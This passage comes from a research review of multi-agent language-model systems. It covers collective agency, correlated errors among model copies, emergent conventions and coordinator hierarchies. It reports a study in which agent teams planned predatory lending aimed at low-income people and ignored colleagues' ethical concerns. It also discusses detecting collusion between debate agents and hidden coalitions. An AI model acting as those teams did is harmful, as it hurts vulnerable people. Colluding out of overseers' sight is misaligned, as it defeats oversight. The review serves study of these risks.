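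The random dictator did badly for a different reason. Once a citizen has been chosen, the country acts exactly like one agent, that citizen. But the model can't predict who will be chosen, and the country's goal changes with each draw. A permanent, known dictator would have made prediction easy, so the test detects whether a group has a stable purpose, but not whether anyone rules it.

This suggests that a group may not need a ruler to act as one agent. Under median voting, no citizen could simply impose a pollution level, yet each country behaved much like a single agent. A voting rule might likewise turn AI agents with different aims into a collective agent with nobody in command, although somebody would still have to run the vote.

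The evidence for this is limited because the simulated citizens all had preferences of the same general shape and voted on a single question. With several linked questions, majority voting could run into the discursive dilemma. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

The translation was also very flexible. The network received the changes for all 1,000 citizens and set one number for each country, and for any five pollution levels there are five numbers that would produce them. A low error may therefore show little more than that pollution responds to preferences in a regular way. Comparing this network with one that predicted pollution directly, without assigning goals to the countries, would show how much the goals add.

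### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) takes a different approach, testing whether the members of a group together carry information that none of them carries alone. This test doesn't require a model of what anyone wants.

Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the group's next result is "too high" exactly when their guesses differ. Neither guess alone gives an observer any information about the result, but together they determine it. Information theorists call this synergy. If the agents always make the same guess, one guess is as informative as both, and they call this redundancy.

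In Riedl's experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react alike, the total swings back and forth. With a target of 200, they might all guess 30, which is too high, and then all guess 10, which is too low. A group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

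Riedl tested 200 groups with each of three prompts. A plain prompt gave only the rules. A persona prompt also gave each agent an occupation, a personality and values. The last prompt included the personas and told the agents to think about what other agents might do. His main measure of synergy was

*S* = *I*(group's error now; group's error next) − Σ *I*(agent's guess now; group's error next)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Σ adds up the values for all ten agents. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do.

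The typical score was positive with all three prompts, but Riedl found stable coordination only among agents told to think about the others. In those groups, sets of three agents carried clear information about the group's next error, while with the plain and persona prompts they carried almost none. The personas gave agents lasting habits, such as guessing low, and the instruction to think about the others sharpened these differences. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit. None of the groups had a leader, and the agents never exchanged messages.

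But the coordinated groups did not find the number significantly more often. Across the experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with both did better. Three other large models gave broadly similar results on the same game, while a small version of Llama mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Every agent's instructions included the group's goal, so the experiment could show a group developing new coordination but not a new goal.

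The results are also much stronger for the groups taken together than for any one group. In one version of the main test, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although about 5% would be expected to pass by chance. An inspector could not rely on this test to decide whether a particular network had become a unit.

A hive mind might get a low score. Suppose ten identical agents always make the same guess, and each agent's guess and the group's current error each carry half a bit of information about the next error. The score is then 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.5, even though the agents act in unison. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue more generally that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. Copies could still complement one another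 if they had different contexts. The test is therefore better at detecting teamwork between different members than at detecting a shared purpose.

### Testing a real network

| Test | What an observer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discursive dilemma | The members' views on linked questions and the rule that combines them | Groups that act together without forming joint judgements |
| Causal test | A proposed goal and a way to change the agents' circumstances | Behaviour while the agents are still learning |
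| Information test | A long record of each agent's actions and the group's results | Groups whose members all act alike |

The causal test is the most demanding because it requires someone to interfere with the network. Hospitals might let a researcher change payments in a simulation, but they are unlikely to allow it on real wards. The models used so far also describe settled behaviour, while agents that learn from each other may keep cycling through strategies. Jørgensen and colleagues propose using their test on language-model agents but have not yet done so. In AI debate, two agents argue against each other to help an overseer find the truth, and the test might help rule out that they are working together.

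The information test requires only observation, but the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of agents. A network of 100 hospital agents contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Riedl and Rosas say that a full breakdown of the information becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers have to examine small subsets or use summary scores. They also say that no single way of measuring synergy suits every case.

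Outsiders may not be able to get the necessary records. Hammond and colleagues warn that even a company with agents in a network may lack the information about other companies' agents needed to measure emergent behaviour.

Even with complete records, one could object that almost anything can be described as pursuing some goal. A river could be said to want to reach the sea. The problem is worse mathematically, because any behaviour perfectly serves a goal that rates every outcome equally. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that assigning such a goal leads to no false predictions, but no useful ones either. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its way of choosing changes in some circumstances. This excludes the river, which flows downhill whether or not there is a sea at the end.

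But this standard is easy to meet, and an observer could still invent a goal afterwards to fit whatever a group had done, so it is safer to name the goal first. Suppose an investigator suspects that the hospitals' agents are jointly trying to keep every intensive-care ward less than 90% full. Before one hospital closes a ward, the investigator can write down what the agents would do if they shared that goal, and what they would do if each cared only about its own hospital. If the predictions match, the shared goal adds nothing to the explanation. If the other hospitals' agents turn away paying patients to make room, and only the shared-goal prediction included this, the investigator has some evidence of a collective agent.

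## Whether copies of one model can think independently

If a hundred hospital agents all forecast a surge, they may have reached that forecast independently, or they may all be repeating the same judgement. The difference matters even if each agent serves only its own hospital, because a group can correct its members' mistakes only if the members make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

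The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much a group gains from independent judgement. Suppose 101 voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the voters are identical and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, do better than chance and judge independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. But if each of the 101 voters were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

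Copies of one model are equally competent, but they fit the assumption of independence poorly because they learned from the same texts and so tend to have the same gaps and make the same mistakes. Developers can make a model choose its words more randomly by raising a setting called temperature, but the copies' answers still vary around the same tendencies.

### How many opinions a thousand copies are worth

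Most groups fall somewhere between independence and identity. Statisticians describe where with the average correlation of the members' errors, *r*, which is 0 if one member's mistakes tell us nothing about another's and 1 if everyone errs together. The effective number of independent opinions is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

where *N* is the number of members. The formula comes from the variance of the group's average, which measures how much luck affects the result. If each member is right with probability *p*, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives this variance as *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*. A smaller group of independent members would have the same variance, and the formula gives its size.

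With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 agents are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3 independent opinions. A hundred such agents are equivalent to 3.26, so the other 900 add less than a tenth of an opinion. The total cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, however many agents there are. Cutting the correlation to 0.03 would make the thousand agents equivalent to about 32 independent opinions.

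Such a correlation can arise when one model answers the same questions repeatedly. Suppose a model is given 100 yes-or-no questions. It answers 70 of them correctly 80% of the time, and the other 30, which contain a trap, only 20% of the time. One copy gets 62% right on average. A majority vote among 1,000 copies gets nearly all of the 70 right and nearly all of the 30 wrong, so it scores about 70%. The correlation in this example is 0.32. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule that, as the number of samples grows, the group's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

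Correlation does less harm when somebody can recognise a correct answer. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof, and a program can check proofs, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. The group needs only one correct proof, not a majority. A thousand copies will still fail if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces. No program can check a forecast of next week's hospital admissions, so hospitals have to rely on the forecasts being independent.

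### Diversity against ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) argued in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* that a group's variety can matter more than its members' skill. In their simulation, solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver checked the values at three fixed distances ahead, moved if it found a higher one, and stopped when none of the three was higher. Another solver then continued from that point. Groups picked at random did better on average than groups of the individually best solvers, because the best solvers were alike and got stuck in the same places.

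Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes no solver always finds the best point, but some solver in the pool can make progress whenever the search is stuck below it. The pool is so large that the top-ranked solvers are all copies of the single best one. A large enough random group contains many types of solver, so it keeps improving the solution after the copies get stuck.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this result is close to an assumption. The theorem compares copies of one imperfect solver with a group assumed to contain whatever it needs to reach the best point. She also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with smoother values, so that success at one point better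 predicted success at nearby points. Expertise then became more useful, and the random groups could lose their advantage.

The theorem is weak as a claim about people because the group that loses in it consists of clones, and no company's ten best engineers are clones. But a company that runs a hundred instances of its best model has built such a group. Whether that group would lose in practice depends on how much the alternative models differ from the best one and how much weaker they are.

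### Similar answers from different models

A hospital might hope to get variety by buying agents from several suppliers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer differently when a question has no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, chose 100, and had each model answer each one 50 times. Software then turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were.

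Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the identical motto for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

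Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all the similarity. Neither team had a matched set of human answers to show whether people's answers would be as similar; people asked for a metaphor about time, for example, might also mention rivers.

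The critics confirmed that one idea dominates. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest used many less common images. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tested. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models can produce other ideas even if they rarely do.

An "artificial hivemind" in this sense is not a hive mind as this report defines it, because similar metaphors are not evidence of the models' aims. Similar metaphors are also not mistakes, so errors on questions with known answers are better evidence of whether a group can correct itself.

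### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

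Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, as expected. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A hospital network that picks the best model from each supplier may therefore get less variety than the list of suppliers suggests.

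Kim and colleagues also simulated job markets in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but an applicant whom the models undervalued would have had few alternatives.

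*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the judgments of a mixed panel of models are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

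All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They were right 90.9% of the time on the 319 pairs where they were unanimous, compared with 63.1% on the rest. Disagreement was therefore still a useful warning, but unanimity was much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would have been.

Human panels did better, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten people across three sets of sentences. But the comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as their own most common answer, so the crowd as a whole could never be wrong, though the models could.

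### Thirty copies in a discussion

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether copies of a small open model correct each other when they can compare answers, using teams of up to 30 copies. In some teams, each copy answered alone and then twice revised its answer after reading everyone else's. In others, each copy reread only its own answer before revising.

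On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model agreed so much from the start that discussion could change little. Thirty copies gave the equivalent of about 1.2 different answers. On maths problems with open-ended answers, the copies began with more variety, but reading one another's work raised their agreement from 0.51 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. These teams levelled off at the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, while teams whose members reread only their own work reached about 6.

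The discussion turned more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse, but the copies that worked alone also improved. Accuracy on the maths problems rose by 16 percentage points with discussion and by 18 without it, so the improvement seems to have come from reconsidering the problems rather than from reading what the others had written. The separate copies gave more varied answers, but that variety included many different wrong answers. Whether one copy was right still largely predicted whether the others were.

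A copy's tendency to conform grew roughly with the number of peers it read per round multiplied by the number of rounds, so reading four peers once had about the same effect as reading one peer in each of four rounds. Restricting which copies can talk to each other therefore slows the loss of variety, but doesn't prevent it if the conversation goes on long enough.

### Conventions that nobody chose

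Copies can also settle on a common choice when there is no correct answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each agent in a pair pick one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent had a memory of its last five pairings, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

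All the agents ended up using the same letter. In three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds, each with as many pairings as there were agents. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. Agents nearly always kept their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match, so a letter with a small lead spread.

The group could have a preference even when its members started with none. In one test with two letters, Q and M, agents with no memories chose each about half the time. After two mismatches in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time. If it had instead played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this pushed whole populations toward M. Testing new agents one at a time would not have revealed the bias.

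The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. With enough of them, the whole population switched. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. In earlier experiments with people, it was about 25%. So an attacker might change a convention among thousands of agents by controlling only a few, but results for one model give little idea of how many agents would be needed for another.

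Larger groups of copies are more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how models responded to each possible history and used these records to simulate much bigger populations. Above a certain size, a population that reached agreement always chose the same word. This size was as small as 2 agents for one combination of model and words, and around 10,000 for another. For the pair "her" and "his", populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of two others on "his", although individual agents had nearly the same preferences in all four models. With another pair of words, interaction reversed the agents' individual preference in groups of six or more Llama agents.

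Adding copies therefore makes the result more certain and more faithful to the model's habits. Unlike adding voters in Condorcet's theorem, it does not bring the group closer to a correct answer.

### A thousand agents and a magnet

In August 2026, news outlets reported, based on a study in *Science Advances*, that 1,000 AI agents had come to agree without being told to. In an earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of the other agents' current opinions, and asked it to choose again. The agents received no reward for agreeing.

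In nearly all of the ten models, an agent's probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0 the agent picks either opinion with equal probability, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins the majority. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

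Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. With a majority force β of 3, the next agent picks that opinion with a probability of 77%. This is higher than its current share of 60%, so the lead tends to grow. With a β of 0.5, the probability is 55% and the lead tends to shrink. The boundary between growing and shrinking is at β = 1.

Full agreement requires a stronger majority force, β, in a larger group. When everyone agrees, an agent that chooses again breaks away with a probability of about *e*^(−2β), which is 0.25% at β = 3. If each agent chooses once per round, that means about one defection every eight rounds in a group of 50, but two or three per round in a group of 1,000. Defections stay rare only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, the majority force also weakened as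 the group grew.

Each model therefore had a group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest group tested. When De Marzo and colleagues let a group of 150 Llama agents split whenever it failed to agree, it broke into smaller groups that held together.

These limits are estimates for models that are several generations old, and the direct measurement of how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model followed the same law, but the earlier version of the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. The models that scored higher on a general knowledge test could usually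 agree in larger groups. If that pattern continues, better models will not make networks more varied.

### Agreement without a shared goal

Neither experiment shows that the agents wanted the group to agree. De Marzo's agents had no common task, and Flint Ashery's earned points only for matching one partner at a time. Öz notes that the thousand agents never had to divide work, pursue a common goal or resist a mistaken majority. Similarly, the near-unanimous joining among some of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't by itself show what those agents were trying to achieve.

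Agents can also share a goal without agreeing. In Riedl's number-guessing game, the agents all worked toward one total, but they would have kept missing it if they had all reacted in the same way.

Suppose the hundred hospital agents all advise buying from the same supplier. An investigator could first hide the agents' recommendations from one another. If they still agree, common training or common information is probably enough to explain the agreement. If they no longer agree, they had been following each other. Neither result would show whether the agents share a goal, so the investigator would still have to test whether they put the group before their own hospitals, as in the intensive-care example.

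Even this test requires seeing what the agents do and why. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, warn that watching behaviour is often not enough to detect a coalition, and propose looking for one in the models' internal representations.

### What makes copies less alike

| Remedy | Evidence | Lower correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Different base models | Mixed teams of small models were worth more opinions than teams of copies, but nine leading models were still worth only about two | Yes, to a limited degree |
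| Different roles | Personas gave Riedl's agents lasting habits | Not shown for errors |
| Private information | Three classifiers built on one model, with different inputs, made complementary errors | Probably, but the evidence is thin |
| Delayed discussion | Copies that did not read each other's maths answers kept more variety | It prevents an increase |
| New wording or higher temperature | Almost no change in Kohli's panel | No |

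Using different base models is the best-supported way to make agents think more independently. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed three small models from different developers in equal numbers, the maximum number of independent opinions a team could be worth rose from 1.2–1.8 to 1.8–2.9, depending on the task. Kohli's result is consistent with this. Two models from one company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, but they were already different models, not copies. Although the two studies measured somewhat different things, both suggest that a mixed team is worth two or three independent opinions, while a team of copies may be worth little more than one.

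Many developers already tell one copy of a model to act as a critic and another as a planner. This can make the agents look at different parts of a problem, but a critic with the same gaps in its knowledge as the planner may overlook the planner's mistakes. Kohli did not test personas, but found that asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation, and the panel's value fell from 2.2 to 1.9 independent votes. Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

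Private information works differently because it gives each copy different evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. All three used the same model but gave it different inputs. A majority vote of the three was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them alone. This is one application, not a controlled test of private information, but it is plausible that the different inputs helped.

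Each hospital's forecast contains an error from the model that all the copies share and an error from the hospital's own incomplete records. Suppose the shared error accounts for 30% of the variance and the local error for 70%. Averaging a hundred forecasts of regional flu would reduce the local part from 70% to 0.7% of the original variance and leave the shared 30% unchanged. The copies could pool information from a hundred hospitals, as Hayek hoped a market would pool local knowledge, but if the model is wrong about how flu spreads, all hundred copies will misinterpret the evidence in the same way.

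The timing of discussion matters for the same reason. If agents record their forecasts before they see anyone else's, the network keeps a hundred reports of local conditions, whereas an early forecast from one hospital may spread to the rest if they talk first. Delaying discussion can't create differences, however, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's copies agreed on most multiple-choice questions before communicating.

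A network can waste the variety among its agents by the way it combines their forecasts. By the formula, a hundred copies with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 3.26 independent opinions. Adding one equally good agent with unrelated errors would raise that by a full opinion, far more than adding 900 more copies would, but only if the network gave the new agent's forecast about a quarter of the total weight. If every agent had one vote, that forecast would get about 1% of the weight.

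## Whether large groups of agents need a coordinator

Someone, or some rule, has to determine how much weight each agent's forecast gets. A coordinator can do this, and can also divide the work, settle conflicts and check results. If groups with a coordinator regularly outperform groups of equals, competition will push networks towards hierarchy, even if nobody wants a centre of control.

### What a coordinator saves and what it costs

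Suppose the hospitals' hundred agents have to check a hundred batches of admission records, and each agent picks a batch at random. The chance that all hundred miss a particular batch is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so they will leave around 37 batches unchecked and check many of the others more than once. A coordinator that assigns each agent a different batch gets all hundred checked in the same time.

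A coordinator can prevent conflicting changes in a similar way, by never giving two agents the same file to edit. It can also stop errors from spreading. If one of 100 agents reads 3 November as 11 March, a coordinator that checks its figures can catch the mistake before the other 99 build their forecasts on them.

But the work then has to pass through the coordinator. Suppose a worker needs 20 minutes for a batch, and the coordinator needs one minute to read each report and assign the next job. The coordinator can keep about 20 workers busy. With 100 workers, each would spend four-fifths of its time waiting. Five deputies with 20 workers each would remove the queue, but the coordinator would see only the deputies' summaries.

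Summaries lose local knowledge, which was Hayek's objection to central planning. A children's hospital might report that admissions are up by a tenth without mentioning that the new patients all attend one school. A coordinator is also a single point of failure, because the workers run out of tasks if it crashes.

Dividing a job among agents can also leave none of them responsible for the whole. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave 12 simulated business and software tasks to single agents and to teams with specialised roles. In every task the teams scored higher on the commercial goal and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank asked how to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged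 this to be predatory lending, while the team drew up a plan aimed at people in low-income areas. Agents that looked up facts or calculated projections kept to their own part, and some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two older models. A coordinator that sees the whole job could catch a plan like the one for the bank, but only if it checks for ethical problems.

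### One budget, several kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with.

In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program combines their answers. In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent in rounds of debate. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the workers and checks their results. The table shows how each team's score compared with the single agent's. On financial analysis, for example, the centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 81%.

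| Task | Single agent's score | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

The kind of task mattered more than whether the team had an orchestrator. Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings. In Minecraft, each step changes the materials available for the next. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while the centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. On the sixth test, a set of command-line tasks, centralised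 teams did 19% worse than a single agent. Across all six tests, the average effect of a team was close to zero.

The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reported that errors compound up to 17 times faster when agents don't share information, and about four times faster with a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from records of how much extra work coordination failures caused, but the teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The extra-work measure did not significantly help to predict performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

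The results for independent teams probably understate what unconnected agents can do, because the program joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. Decentralised teams, whose agents talk as equals, did not save much effort compared with centralised ones. By the researchers' measure, coordination added 263% to the work of a single agent in decentralised teams, 285% in centralised teams and 515% in hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers. On the tests in the table, hybrids beat the other teams only where a single agent did better than every team.

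The comparison gives good evidence that the structure of a task matters, but little evidence about how a thousand current agents should organise themselves. No team had more than four agents, and the strongest models tested (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) date from 2025.

### Teams against one agent with more time

A coordinator is worth having only if the group itself is worth having. Researchers at Stanford found that a single agent usually did at least as well on text-only reasoning problems as a team with the same computing budget, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Some relevant information can get lost each time one agent passes work to another. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the text that the agents had to read, because splitting up the work helped to filter out the noise. *Multi-Agent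 Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) extends the finding to 134 simulated household tasks. A team with three roles and a single agent each completed 73.9% of the tasks, even though the team used two to three times as much computing.

In September 2026, however, researchers from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley reported that teams scored higher on some tests than single agents given plenty of time and resources, according to Understanding AI. A team also finished one task that the single agent had failed entirely. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress as they worked.

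*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) supports this by comparing a single agent with a team using the same model. For $300 each, the single agent improved the performance of software on an AMD chip by a factor of 1.65, and the team by a factor of 2.13. On a second job, using Mac computers, the two were close after spending $200 each, with the single agent ahead on the workload it had been working on and the team ahead on two workloads the researchers had held back. The team then kept improving its program because it could spend $509 within the 20-hour limit, while the single agent had time to spend only $200.

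A job can also be too large for one agent to attend to. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes on a map. The team met the target in 39 of 40 runs, against 32 for a single agent. The researchers then doubled the task to two floors, and each team member saw only its own floor. The team met both targets in 19 runs. The single agent, which had to consider both floors together, met them in 9. Taking the best of six single-agent attempts raised that to 16, so part of the team's advantage came from having more tries.

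### How equal agents became planners and workers

Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, adopted a hierarchy of agents through trial and error. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes the company's attempts to keep hundreds of agents working on one project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. The agents began as equals, according to a case study by ZenML. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing it so that no two agents could take the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

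For example, if an agent must hold the lock for 40% of the time it works on each job, the group can do at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 agents' worth of work, however many agents it has.

Cursor then let the agents read the file freely, and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was less fragile, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. No agent took charge of a problem from start to finish. The company next gave the agents separate roles. Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete, according to a post by the developer Simon Willison (2026) with the same title as Lin's. A later version put a root planner above the other planners and ran thousands of agents to build a web browser, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*.

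The shared file could prevent two agents from taking the same job, but it gave no agent a reason to take a hard one, which is an argument for a planner. However, Cursor was redesigning its own product rather than running a controlled experiment, and different instructions might have led the equal agents to take on harder jobs.

The AI company Cohere tested the leader's role more carefully by having agents recreate 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average, and a leader with workers passed 61.8%. With more detailed instructions, the single agent rose to 57.7% and the team to 63.1%. Better instructions alone therefore gave the single agent more than half of the original gain from using a team. The teams cost four to seven times as much as the single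 agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that they also took more than three times as long if the leader waited for its workers.

Kim and colleagues found that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Cohere's team helped even though its single agent was above that level, so 45% is not a fixed limit for newer models, at least when the team is allowed to use more resources.

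Cohere's most useful workers were investigators. When the leader used workers only to find out how the original program behaved, and then wrote the code itself, the score was 63.6%. With workers at every stage, it was 63.2% at about twice the cost. With a cheaper model for the workers, increasing the number of investigators from 2 to 16 raised the score from 59.6% to 61.8%. Using more than four workers to write code lowered the score slightly. Extra investigators could tell the leader more about the program, but extra coders only divided the same plan into smaller pieces.

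Groups of equals can also waste their best member's knowledge. Researchers at Emory University and Stanford found that teams didn't match their most capable member even when told who that was, according to Infobae. The teams settled between the expert's view and everyone else's, and the problem grew with team size. A coordinator could follow the expert instead, if it chose the right one.

### Coordinating through the work itself

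A group of agents can avoid both waiting for a leader and debating endlessly by using stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) recounts that Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build nests. Material left by one termite attracts further deposits.

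In SwarmWorld, an experiment by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler at MIT, 200 language-model agents had to build devices that would help a simulated landscape withstand drought, pollution and storms. They all started out the same, and none had a role or a manager. Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo* describes four versions:

- The agents could talk, teach, trade and edit the programs on one another's devices.
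- They could not communicate, but could inspect existing devices and copy their programs.
- They could neither communicate nor copy programs, and saw only physical changes such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of material.
- A hundred agents worked in a hundred separate worlds, with the same number of decisions in total, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

In one case an agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it on its own device to compare the two. The agents could therefore develop the design without discussing it.

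The researchers then removed all the agents and measured how well the devices kept working through a series of disasters. Devices from the third version, where agents shared only the physical world, scored 0.0446 on average, about 25% higher than the 0.0356 scored by the best of the separate worlds. The separate agents remained competitive at producing the single best device, according to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026). The paper, as quoted in Downes's *SwarmWorld* (2026), calls the advantage of sharing a world "bounded" and greatest when success depends on building and maintaining many technologies together.

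The agents also divided the work without instructions. Some travelled and experimented, while others stayed near the devices to build and repair them. Over shorter periods, the same agent might build, maintain and then coordinate. The group formed local clusters joined by a limited number of hubs. Some agents therefore became better connected than others, but none directed the whole group.

This is the best evidence here that 200 agents can accumulate useful work without a manager. But the experiment compared a shared world with isolation, not with a managed team, which might have done better still. The researchers also gave every agent the same task, so the agents had no competing aims to settle.

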